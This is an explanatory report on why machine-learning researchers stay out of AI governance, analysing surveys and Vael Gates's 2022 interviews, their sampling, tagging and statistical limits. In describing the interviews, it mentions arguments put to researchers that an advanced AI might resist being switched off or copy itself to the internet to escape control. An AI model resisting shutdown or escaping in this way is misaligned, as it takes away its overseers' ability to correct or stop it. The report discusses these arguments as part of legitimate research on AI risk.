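# Why Machine-Learning Researchers Do Not Engage with AI Governance: Evidence from Surveys and Interviews

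## Who is asked, and what engaging with AI governance means

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Machine-learning researchers, who work on programs that learn from data, know the technology better than almost anyone, but some of them stay out of policy. When an interviewer asks for their views, they may answer that politicians do not understand AI, that policy has nothing to do with their research, or that it is too early to make rules for machines nobody has built. How common these answers appear depends a good deal on which researchers the interviewer reached and how the question was worded.

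### The researchers, and who wants their help

Nobody keeps a register of machine-learning researchers, so surveys find them through their papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that built its own list from people with papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before peer review. Several other teams start from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In practice, a "machine-learning researcher" is somebody who has recently written a paper. This includes doctoral students, scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and, on arXiv, some social scientists who study AI, but excludes engineers who build commercial systems and publish nothing.

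Most respondents are academics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and academics were also the majority in Vael Gates's *Interviews*, 97 conversations from early 2022. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), by contrast, 11 of the 25 interviewees worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Everyone working at such a company when interviewed described regular discussions at work about AI taking over AI research, while the academics had often given the idea little thought. Results from a mostly academic sample may therefore not apply to researchers at these companies.

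Governments want these people's help because AI rules raise technical questions that officials cannot answer alone. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and specialists are needed to judge which tests qualify. A law also needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for danger, but officials can hardly settle the question without them. Companies need the same expertise because they must run the tests that the AI Act requires.

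According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations in three countries, officials tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. If the academics stay away, the remaining advice is likely to come from people with a commercial stake.

### What counts as taking part

Engagement means taking part in governance, for example by advising officials, answering consultations, signing public letters or working on policy research. The AI researcher David Krueger did so when he gave evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee. The transcript on openparliament.ca records a call for independent experts to see how companies build their systems, including what data they use.

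Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, who surveyed researchers in 2019, write in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers play a part in governance through "their work, advocacy, and choice of employment". This is true, but it would be too broad as a definition of engagement, because every researcher has a job and would therefore count as engaged. Under the narrower meaning, a researcher can choose not to engage, and designing a safer algorithm, however useful to society, is not by itself engagement with governance.

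Discussions of researchers who "don't engage" with AI governance tend to treat four different situations as one. Suppose a government publishes a draft law on large AI models and invites comments. One researcher opposes regulation and tells her colleagues that the law would be a disaster for small laboratories. A second thinks the law is overdue but ignores the invitation to comment, so he favours regulation without taking part. A third, a doctoral student, has never thought about the subject and has no opinion. A fourth submits a comment, and so takes part whether he supports or opposes the law.

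Opinion and participation are thus separate matters. The opponent of the draft law might well testify against it, which would make her more engaged than the colleague who supports it. Readers therefore cannot infer wide engagement from a survey that finds wide support for regulation, or hostility from one that finds little engagement.

### The three objections

The expertise objection is that policymakers know too little about AI to govern it well, or that the researcher knows too little about policy to help. These are different claims, so a combined count of them is hard to interpret. The relevance objection is that policy has no bearing on the researcher's own work. The timing objection is that it is too early to make policy on advanced AI.

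Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the thinking work people do. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Studies word their questions about it differently. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked about the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable and deliberately left the term undefined. Two researchers who both say "too early" may therefore be thinking of quite different systems.

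### How analysts count reasons

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed AI researchers on why they do or do not run studies with human participants. It used a closed question, which gives respondents a list of answers to choose from. They rated barriers from 1 to 5, including lack of time, worries about their careers and a preference for leaving such work to other disciplines. Nobody appears to have given machine-learning researchers a comparable list about policy. Most of what is known about their reasons for not engaging comes from open questions, which respondents answer in their own words, or is inferred from questions about ethics, safety and risk.

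Many of the open questions come from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a fixed set of questions but may add or skip some. Field and colleagues had 14 core questions for interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. They asked how to reduce the risks of AI that does AI research, and whether there were "red lines" that should trigger a response from developers or governments. A question about an international treaty was optional. This flexibility lets the interviewer find out what somebody means by an answer, but as a result not everyone answers the same questions.

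Analysts count similar answers in interviews by giving them the same label, or tag. For example, "The people writing these laws have never trained a model" and "they're all lawyers" might both get the tag *policymakers don't know enough*. But two analysts could easily tag the same answer differently. If someone says that parliament will never keep up, one analyst might read it as a remark about ignorance and the other as a remark about slowness. Careful teams therefore have more than one person tag the same text and compare the results. Field and colleagues could not report such a comparison because the first author developed the tags alone. For some of the charts, they used an AI system, Claude, to sort the interviewees' positions.

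The form of the question can matter more than the tagging. Suppose 100 researchers take no part in policy, and 60 of them believe that officials know too little about AI. When an interviewer asks all of them why they stay out, most give the one or two reasons that come to mind first. Many say they are busy, and only 20 mention officials' lack of knowledge. A month later, a colleague sends the same researchers a list of ten reasons to tick, including "policymakers do not know enough about AI". The 60 who already believed this tick it, and so do 10 others who had never considered it but find it plausible once they read it. The interviewer reports 20% and the colleague 70%, even though no one's beliefs changed before the list arrived.

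If the interviewer ran short of time and put the question to only 30 of the 100 people, about six would mention the officials. Counted out of 100, that would look like a fringe opinion, although 60 people hold it. This is a real concern for Gates's interviews, where only 28 of the 97 people have an answer on policy.

When people give reasons in their own words, the number who mention a reason is a rough minimum for the number who hold it. These counts are useful for showing which reasons are uppermost in people's minds, but people may also hold reasons they don't mention. When people choose reasons from a list, the count tends to be too high, because agreeing is easy and the list can suggest reasons they hadn't thought of.

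Real surveys show gaps of this kind. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms from AI, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, according to the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2025). When the same survey asked an open question about the one thing that most worried them, 8.8% of the answers concerned misinformation. Part of the gap arises because the open question asked for only one worry, so the example is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

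Something similar happens with questions closer to policy. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as making companies report their progress. Their detailed results count five people who clearly preferred such measures to fixed limits, often without being asked about it directly. Both statements can be true, because someone can favour transparency measures without preferring them to fixed limits. But a reader who saw only the count of five would badly underestimate support for transparency measures.

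Small changes in wording also affect answers. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance 34 years ahead among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, but 17 years ahead among those who gave years for set probabilities.

### Who answers, and who does not

A survey can include only people in its sampling frame, the list from which the research team draws the people it invites. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML for their 2022 survey, and added four more publication venues in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the frame still left out conferences on AI and ethics. This omission matters for governance because researchers who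 attend those conferences are presumably among the most likely to be interested in policy.

The share of invited people who answered was 17% for Grace and colleagues in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Field and colleagues conducted 25 interviews from 182 invitations, about 14%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire; about 5% of those invited finished it. These rates are ordinary for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and rates nearer 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited.

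A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who answer differ from those who don't, an error known as non-response bias. If people ignored the invitation at random, the few who replied would still resemble the rest. But there is reason to expect bias here, because researchers who think the social side of AI is not their concern, or who have no free time, have the same reasons to ignore a survey about AI and society as to ignore a government consultation. The researchers whose reasons for not engaging are of most interest may therefore be the hardest to reach.

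The direction of the non-response bias is uncertain, because very engaged researchers can ignore surveys as well as disengaged ones. Mitchell, who works on AI ethics, was invited to the 2023 survey and did not respond. She explained that she generally ignores strangers who e-mail her asking for more work, and suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or keen to make their voices heard.

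To guard against a skewed sample, Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject beforehand, and compared reply rates across groups, most of which were similar. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is evidence against the sample being full of enthusiasts. These checks are more reassuring about the forecasts than about engagement, because nobody knows how many non-respondents also stay out of policy.

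### The main studies

Most of the evidence comes from eight surveys and sets of interviews. They include AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of the survey series that Grace leads, and a 2024 survey of AI experts by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The years given are when the teams collected their answers.

| Study | Year | People approached | Number who took part | Questions bearing on policy |
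|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | Attitudes to the ethics and governance of AI |
| *Interviews* (Gates) | 2022 | Mostly a random draw from NeurIPS and ICML submissions | 97, of whom 28 have an answer on policy | Open question on how much they think about AI policy and what they think of it |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Priority of research on reducing AI risks; nothing on taking part in policy |
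| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | As in 2022, with more on possible harms |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | Expected impacts of advanced AI |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 in the analysis | What regulators should consider, limits on training data, government funding |
| Pew Research Center | 2024 | People Pew classed as AI experts | 1,013 | Governance and responsibility for AI |
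| Field and colleagues | 2025 | Researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 25 | Ways to reduce risk, red lines, an optional question on a treaty |

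## The 2022 interviews that asked researchers about AI policy

*Interviews* is the only one of the eight studies in the table that asked machine-learning researchers an open question about how much they think about AI policy. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held the 97 conversations in February and March 2022. Gates mainly wanted to know how researchers respond to arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and policy was a side topic. Of the 97 people, 95 have an answer on whether advanced AI would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and 28 have one on policy.

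### Who Gates interviewed, and how

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees at random from researchers with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. According to the study's website, the random draw was from researchers who had submitted papers, but Gates (2022) said in a talk at Stanford that June that it was from those whose papers had been accepted. Both conferences reject most submissions, so a list of accepted authors would be shorter and would leave out many beginners.

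The 97 conversations came from two projects. Gates interviewed 86 people for a university study between 2 February and 4 March. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes the other project, which had 11 participants. Six of them came from the conferences, and the other five were generally more senior people whom Gates considered "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety". Gates paid the participants in both projects, and offered more in the smaller one.

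The invitation described the project as a study of how AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field". It left out AI safety and the dangers of advanced AI because Gates wanted to avoid attracting people who already cared about them, but one of its two sample questions was about the largest benefits and risks of AI.

Gates later recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was usually below 5%, lower than in any of the surveys described above. At that rate, 92 interviews would have required more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the low response rate favoured "friendly, sociable people" who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the money.

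Those who took part were mostly young men at universities. Of the 97 participants, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were doctoral students. Only three were full professors. The median age, estimated from graduation dates, was 30. Officials drafting laws rarely seek advice from doctoral students, so these answers may not reflect the views of the senior researchers whom governments consult.

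Each conversation took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates usually began by asking researchers what excited and worried them about AI and what the world might look like in fifty or more years. Gates then asked when, if ever, there would be AI with the mental abilities to run a company, and gave two arguments that such a system would be dangerous. The first was that it would fail to pursue exactly the goals its designers had in mind, and the second was that it would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Questions about policy generally came later, and some conversations ran out of time before reaching them.

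Gates also argued back. When interviewees said that people could physically stop a dangerous machine, Gates often replied that a machine as intelligent as a person might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. When others said that machines could never be creative, Gates pointed out that evolution had produced creative humans without a designer. A debate like this can show how firmly someone holds a view, which a questionnaire cannot easily do, but it can also change the view the interviewer is trying to record.

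Gates had some interest in changing the researchers' views. During one interview, Gates described themself as part of the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make advanced AI do what people want. Gates also recommended the first transcripts to readers planning "outreach with AI researchers", and gave advice on how to change established researchers' minds. About half of those who answered a follow-up e-mail some months later said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

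The question order probably made advanced AI seem more urgent in the policy answers. Somebody who has just spent half an hour discussing machines that resist being switched off has an obvious reason to say that governments should regulate them, and may hesitate to tell the same interviewer that it is too early to act. The size of the effect is unknown because Gates had no comparison group that heard the policy question first.

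Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and some researchers brought up the war. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. The Biden administration's executive order on AI and the final version of the EU's AI Act did not exist yet either, so researchers had little AI-specific law to comment on.

### The policy question

Gates asked "How much do you think about policy", followed by "what are your opinions about policy oriented around AI?" The published tags mostly cover the second question. No tag distinguishes people who thought about policy every week from those who had never considered it before.

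Neither half covers whether the researcher takes part in policy, or why not. A researcher who says that politicians do not understand AI may have given up on them, or may plan to explain it to them. The table below therefore records beliefs that could keep researchers out of policy, but that effect is inferred.

Gates did not ask everyone the question. The team's note about this is awkwardly worded, but it probably means that Gates usually left the question out, and asked it more often when it was early in the study, when there was time to spare, or when the interviewee seemed passionate about the subject. Taken literally, the note means that Gates tended to skip the question in those situations, which would be a strange way to run an interview.

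Two of the transcripts fit the second reading. In an interview from 2 February, the first day of the university study, the interviewer asked about policymakers in a planned section on other people's perceptions of AI. In one from 24 March, the interviewer did not ask about them, although the interviewee had named government surveillance and military targeting as risks of AI within the first two minutes.

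If the second reading is right, the 28 people with an answer include too many who enjoy talking about policy and too few who find it dull or remote, who would be most likely to call it irrelevant to their work. If the literal reading is right, the bias is in the opposite direction.

### What the 28 people answered

The team gave each answer one or more tags. The table lists all of them, in slightly tidied wording.

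| Tag | People | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers don't know enough | 11 | 39% |
| We need regulation | 6 | 21% |
| Regulate AGI | 6 | 21% |
| Worldwide regulation and market incentives | 6 | 21% |
| Don't know the space well | 5 | 18% |
| We need regulation, but don't slow down research | 5 | 18% |
| Scrutiny should be done by specialists | 4 | 14% |
| Should work on near-term issues | 4 | 14% |
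| More education needed | 4 | 14% |
| Not relevant to my work | 2 | 7% |
| Too slow | 2 | 7% |
| Physical harm versus non-physical harm | 1 | 4% |

The counts add up to 56, an average of two tags per person, so adding rows together can count the same person more than once. For example, the counts for the four tags that mention regulation add up to 23, but they could represent as few as six people if the same people received several of those tags.

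The expertise objection is the most common of the three. Eleven people said that policymakers do not know enough. The tag "Don't know the space well" is harder to interpret because the tags are short and the team did not define them. It probably describes researchers who said they knew little about policy, since a separate tag covered policymakers' lack of knowledge. If so, it is the other half of the expertise objection, and between 11 and 16 people expressed at least one half.

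Four interviewees wanted specialists to scrutinise AI systems on the public's behalf, which would require at least some specialists to take part. Their answers suggest that a low opinion of officials' knowledge need not lead researchers to withdraw, although the counts do not show whether these four also complained about policymakers.

Only two people said policy was not relevant to their work. This is surprisingly few, given that interviewees who declined to work on AI alignment often said the problem was not theirs to address. Selective questioning may explain some of the difference.

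None of the tags is for the view that it is too early to make policy. "Too slow" most naturally means that lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology. Somebody who holds that view wants officials to move faster, which is almost the opposite of thinking it is too early. "Should work on near-term issues" is closer. A researcher who wants governments to deal with biased algorithms or surveillance first may well think that rules for advanced AI can wait, but could also think that they will never be needed.

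### Timing and relevance in researchers' own words

Researchers did raise the timing objection in the interviews, mostly when answering other questions. The example most closely related to policy comes from David Duvenaud, a statistics professor who works on machine learning and agreed to be named in his published transcript. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates asked him, in place of the standard question, whether there were "things that should be happening right now" for policymakers and the media.

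Duvenaud replied, "I don't really think so," and repeated a question he had heard from someone else: "What should people have been doing in 1939 to prepare for nuclear weapons?" A little later he said there were "no concrete actions that I can think to take right now".

The comparison with 1939 implies that nobody can write useful rules for a technology whose final form is unknown. But 1939 is an awkward example, because physicists did engage with the government that year, even though they could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and urging closer contact between the government and physicists.

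In Duvenaud's case, "nothing to do yet" reflects a lack of good options more than a belief that advanced AI is far away. Most of his answer concerned the field of AI safety research, which he admired and did not want to see grow too quickly. He expected costly systems to start doing some professional work, such as a lawyer's, within five or ten years, and he had spent hundreds of hours thinking about the subject.

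The same interview contains another possible reason for avoiding policy, which none of the twelve tags covers. Duvenaud worried that governments would use AI to control what people say and believe. He also expected AI to become a political battleground, full of "horrible, pointless, zero sum arguments". He did not say that these fears kept him out of policy, but a researcher who shared them could easily stay away even if officials were well informed and the laws were relevant.

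In a second transcript, Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the interviewee raises both relevance and timing, though the discussion concerns research on AI risk and not policy. Gates asked the interviewee, a computational neuroscientist who studies the brain with mathematical models, what would cause them to work on preventing long-term risks from AI. The neuroscientist did not think their field was "one that's really contributing to this problem", and said they would worry more given "huge evidence of the near advent" of generally intelligent systems.

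Gates agreed this time that computational neuroscience was unlikely to contribute much to the danger. The neuroscientist then volunteered that anyone who understands the algorithms has something of "a duty to stand up" to such dangers should they appear. But the neuroscientist had their own interests and priorities, and AI risk was "something to get to eventually". An analyst would have to choose between several tags for this answer, or use them all. The same person might well give a similar reply to a government consultation.

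Researchers gave more arguments about timing when Gates asked about the dangers of advanced AI. In the Stanford talk, Gates reported that some thought it hard to predict how future systems would fail until those systems were closer to being built. Seven of the 97 said they would need to know what type of advanced AI people were building before they could make it safe. Gates had some sympathy with this view. Researchers who worried about AI in the 1950s could have made little progress, because nobody then knew about deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Gates thought it would be reasonable to wait if advanced AI were 300 years away.

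Other interviewees expected that if research were heading towards something dangerous, people would notice and stop it in time, without any special preparation. Gates was often sceptical, because so much money and power would be behind the technology by then. The interviewees' view came up in a discussion of forecasts, but it is also a view about governance. It makes early policy seem unnecessary, because a researcher who expects governments to react once the danger is visible would expect to lose little by waiting.

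Some of the machine-learning researchers who gave these answers clearly think it is too early to design safety measures, and many of their arguments would also apply to laws. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the table that researchers do not think it is too early for policy. Gates did not ask about this, so it is unknown how many would extend their arguments to laws.

### How much the percentages can bear

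A sample of 28 is small. Even if Gates had picked these people at random, the share who complained about policymakers could easily be ten percentage points away from the share among researchers in general. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, puts a range around the figure. Let p be the share in the sample, n the number of people, and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The centre of the interval is

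(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

and it extends on each side by

z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

Eleven of the 28 people said that policymakers don't know enough, so p is 39%. The centre is 40.6% and the interval extends 17.0 points each way, from about 24% to 58%. Five people (18%) said they don't know the space well, with an interval from 8% to 36%. Two people (7%) called policy irrelevant to their work, with an interval from about 2% to 23%. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from p, would start this last interval at −2%, which is impossible.

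The same method applies to an answer that nobody gave. If none of 28 randomly chosen researchers said that it was too early for policy, the interval would still extend to about 12%. Even in a well-run sample, the lack of a tag for this objection would therefore be compatible with one researcher in nine volunteering it.

These intervals understate the uncertainty. They account only for random sampling error, but Gates did not choose the 28 at random, and not every tag is correct.

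Dividing by all 97 interviewees gives 11% for the complaint about policymakers, but it does not solve the first problem, because 69 of them have no recorded answer. If all 69 would have made the complaint, the true figure would be 80 out of 97, or 82%. Without some assumption about the missing answers, the figure could be anywhere from 11% to 82%. For the relevance objection, the range is 2% to 73%. The extremes are far-fetched, but they show how much the results depend on the missing answers.

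More modest assumptions could still reverse the order of the objections. Suppose that Gates had asked everybody, and that 20 of the 69 had said policy had nothing to do with their research, while none had mentioned officials' ignorance. The relevance objection would then come from 22 of 97 people, or 23%, twice the figure for the complaint about policymakers. These numbers are invented, but they are not absurd if Gates mostly asked people who seemed interested in policy.

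The tagging adds more error. Someone other than the interviewer did most of it, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. The tagging was not blind, so the taggers could know whose answer they were reading and what else that person had said. Gates did not recheck all the tags, and the team calls the process "somewhat haphazard".

These counts are so small that a few tagging errors could change them substantially. If three of the 11 complaints about policymakers were really about the pace of legislation, the figure would fall from 39% to 29%. A single wrong tag could halve the count for the relevance objection or raise it by half.

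The team's tags for each person's area of research raise some doubt about its tags for policy opinions. The team tagged research areas once from the interviews and again from people's websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two sets did not match closely. Some of the mismatch is natural, since people may describe their work differently to a stranger. But the team trusted the second set more, partly because the tagger had more experience by then. Policy opinions are harder to classify than research areas, and the team tagged them only once.

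After the interviews, Gates asked the 86 people in the university study for permission to publish their anonymised transcripts, and 72 agreed. With the 11 from the smaller project, 83 of the 97 conversations are available, along with sample quotations for most of the tags. The team has invited others to tag the material more systematically. A second tagger could not recover answers to a question that Gates never asked, but could correct the counts and look for policy opinions elsewhere in the conversations.

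## The objection that policymakers, or researchers, know too little

In Gates's interviews, 11 of the 28 people who gave an answer on policy said that policymakers do not know enough, which made this the most common complaint. Some researchers feel that they themselves know too little about law and politics to help. Either belief may be accurate, and one person can hold both. Whether these beliefs justify staying out of policy is harder to settle, because the officials who know least are also the ones who most need advice.

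### Rules that rest on technical mistakes

The first argument for leaving AI rules to specialists is that a technical mistake can do damage. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) take an example from aviation in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Engineers at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had not fully understood the risk and had classed the software as low-risk, so it was not examined more closely. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed.

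Regulation can also do harm. A badly designed requirement to register AI models may burden research without making anyone safer, and a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a small competitor.

Researchers have criticised a technical definition in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a model may solve harder problems if it works for longer on each answer, but that extra computation does not count towards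 the training total. Better training methods also let newer models match older ones that used far more computation.

Enforcement is also difficult. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, regulators had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model, so they relied on developers to report it.

The threshold may not have come from ignorance. The Act allows the Commission to change the number and to designate smaller models as risky, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is safe. Some specialists, including the computing-policy researcher Lennart Heim, defend thresholds as a first filter because developers can estimate training compute in advance. The drafters seem to have known that the measure was crude and chosen it anyway. Hooker's criticism may still be right, but more technical knowledge would not necessarily have changed their minds.

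The aviation case also complicates the idea that specialists should judge, because they are more useful as judges if they have no stake in the answer. The FAA had delegated some of its safety work to Boeing employees, and a congressional investigation found that the company withheld important information about MCAS. Something similar could happen with AI. Laws often leave the details to technical standards, and Reuel and colleagues point out that the bodies writing those standards rely mainly on the industry they are supposed to restrain.

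### Researchers who lack training in policy

A researcher who understands neural networks may not know which agency could enforce a rule or whether a court would uphold it. Some questions that look technical are partly political.

Bias is a good example. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems are expected to look for bias in their data, but according to Reuel and colleagues there is no universally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical specification. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Of 100 young applicants, 50 would default, and of 100 older applicants, 20 would. In each age group, the program flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default. By these two measures, it treats young and old alike.

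But the program flags 50 of the young applicants, 10 of them wrongly, or 20% of the 50 who would have repaid. It flags 20 of the older applicants, 4 of them wrongly, or 5% of the 80 who would have repaid. A reliable young applicant is therefore four times as likely to be turned away as a reliable older one. As long as the two groups default at different rates, no program can equalise all three measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly. A researcher can prove this to a parliamentary committee, but the proof does not settle which kind of unfairness the committee should accept.

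Researchers can also go wrong when they turn a forecast about technology into advice about institutions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Programs did become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals were still short of them in 2025. A health ministry that had followed Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse.

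Evidence about how well researchers understand policy is scarce, and the closest studies are of students. *Assessing computer science student attitudes towards AI ethics and policy* surveyed 117 students at a large American public university in autumn 2024 and interviewed 13 of them about subjects including government regulation. It would be unwise to generalise from so few students at one university to people who publish at NeurIPS.

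In a larger set of interviews, with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering, most felt unprepared for the ethical problems that AI would raise in their jobs, according to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository. Students said their courses often left the subject out or treated it as a "soft skill". The interviews concerned professional ethics, not legislation, but people who feel unready for an ethical problem at work would probably feel no readier to comment on a draft law. Some published researchers also felt unqualified to describe the social consequences of their papers when NeurIPS required it in 2020.

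### The deficit model

The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers whether they agreed that most people fail to understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed with each statement. The full report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public.

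The deficit model is the assumption that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it, and that a clear explanation would win them over.

Sociologists of science have doubted this idea for decades, partly because of a study of sheep farmers in north-west England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the Cumbrian hills and the government banned the sale of sheep. Officials first said the ban would last three weeks. They relied on research on clay soils, which lock caesium away, but the soil on the hills was acid and peaty, and grass kept taking the caesium up. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had good reasons to distrust the experts, who had been confident and wrong, and had ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze.

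A 2008 analysis by Nick Allum and colleagues, covering 193 surveys in 40 countries, found that people who knew more about science were slightly more favourable to it. Educating people would therefore remove only a little of the disagreement.

The same seems to hold for AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, yet can be more worried about some of its risks. In a survey of 3,513 British adults, Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned about tools such as facial recognition in policing. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that worked on the survey, told Communications of the ACM that such tools affect minority communities disproportionately. The respondents' concern does not depend on whether they know how the software recognises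 a face.

The UCL statements were about "most people", so they do not measure what researchers think of officials. The same survey's open question about what worried respondents most is slightly more relevant. About 5.4% of the answers concerned non-experts' misunderstanding of AI, and 1.6% concerned whether even experts understand it. Another 4% concerned regulation, but this category combines fears of too much, too little and badly made regulation. One respondent feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

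Researchers could easily extend the deficit model from the public to politicians. A researcher who sees a minister back a rule she thinks is foolish may assume that he does not understand the technology. She can test this by explaining the technical problem to him. If he understands it and still prefers the rule, perhaps because a crude rule is easier to enforce, then ignorance was not the reason he backed it.

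However, the sociologists' criticism should not excuse officials who do know too little. An engineer who certifies aircraft software has to understand how it works, even though members of the public can reasonably distrust the manufacturer without that knowledge. The expertise objection is fair when a decision depends on a technical fact, but much weaker when people agree on the facts and disagree about how much risk to accept.

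### A lack of knowledge or a lack of trust

"They don't know enough" may also be a polite way to express distrust. The most useful figures on distrust come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

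| Confidence | In the US government | In US companies |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 3% |
| Quite a bit | 11% | 13% |
| Some | 30% | 27% |
| Not too much | 44% | 39% |
| None | 9% | 16% |
| Not sure | 3% | 1% |
| No answer | 1% | 1% |

Of the experts Pew surveyed, 53% had little or no confidence in the government and 55% had little or no confidence in companies. The companies that build AI clearly understand it, so the experts who distrusted them must have had some other reason, such as the companies' incentives. Experts may also distrust the government for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Pew did not ask for reasons, so the survey does not show how many of the 53% lacked confidence because they thought officials knew too little.

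Among American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. The experts were somewhat less distrustful. This also suggests that their low confidence does not come mainly from seeing technical errors that other people miss, since that would probably make them more distrustful than the public. However, experts may simply trust institutions more in general.

Experts' views of companies depended more on where they worked than their views of the government did. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts at private businesses. For the government, the figures were 56% and 48%, which Pew Research Center describes as similar. Both groups presumably understand the technology about equally well, so the large gap in confidence in companies probably reflects loyalty to them or experience of working inside them.

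Low confidence in the government did not turn most experts against regulation. 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 28% worried more that it would go too far, and 16% were unsure. Because 53% doubted the government and 56% worried more that it would do too little, at least 9% must have held both views. The overlap could be much larger.

One university expert expressed several of these attitudes in a follow-up interview with Pew. The expert said that, judging by their hearings, members of Congress "don't understand it at all". The expert also doubted that Congress could bring in enough specialists to regulate AI, but thought regulation was very important. Tagging this answer only as *policymakers don't know enough* would omit the doubt about hiring and the support for regulation.

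These results describe a wider group than machine-learning researchers. Pew Research Center drew its list from 21 conferences, including NeurIPS, trade shows and events such as the AI and Algorithms in Government Conference. Some respondents probably worked on policy already. About 13% of the 7,933 people invited answered, and 40% of respondents were students. Respondents answered before the 2024 presidential election, and their confidence may have changed with the administration.

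Researchers trust some institutions more than others. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, they placed high trust in international and scientific organisations. A researcher who refuses to advise a national government might therefore agree to advise a scientific body.

### Whether ignorance is a reason to stay away

Reuel and colleagues see the knowledge gap as a reason for researchers to engage. They compared laws and policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research, and found that many of the rules assume tools that do not exist or do not work reliably. In 2024, for example, there was no robust way to stop a language model from revealing personal information under a determined attack. Tests for many kinds of risk did not exist, and detecting AI-generated text or images without a watermark was difficult. Governments had adopted these policies anyway,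 and the mistakes will remain in force if the people who could build the tools or correct the rules stay away.

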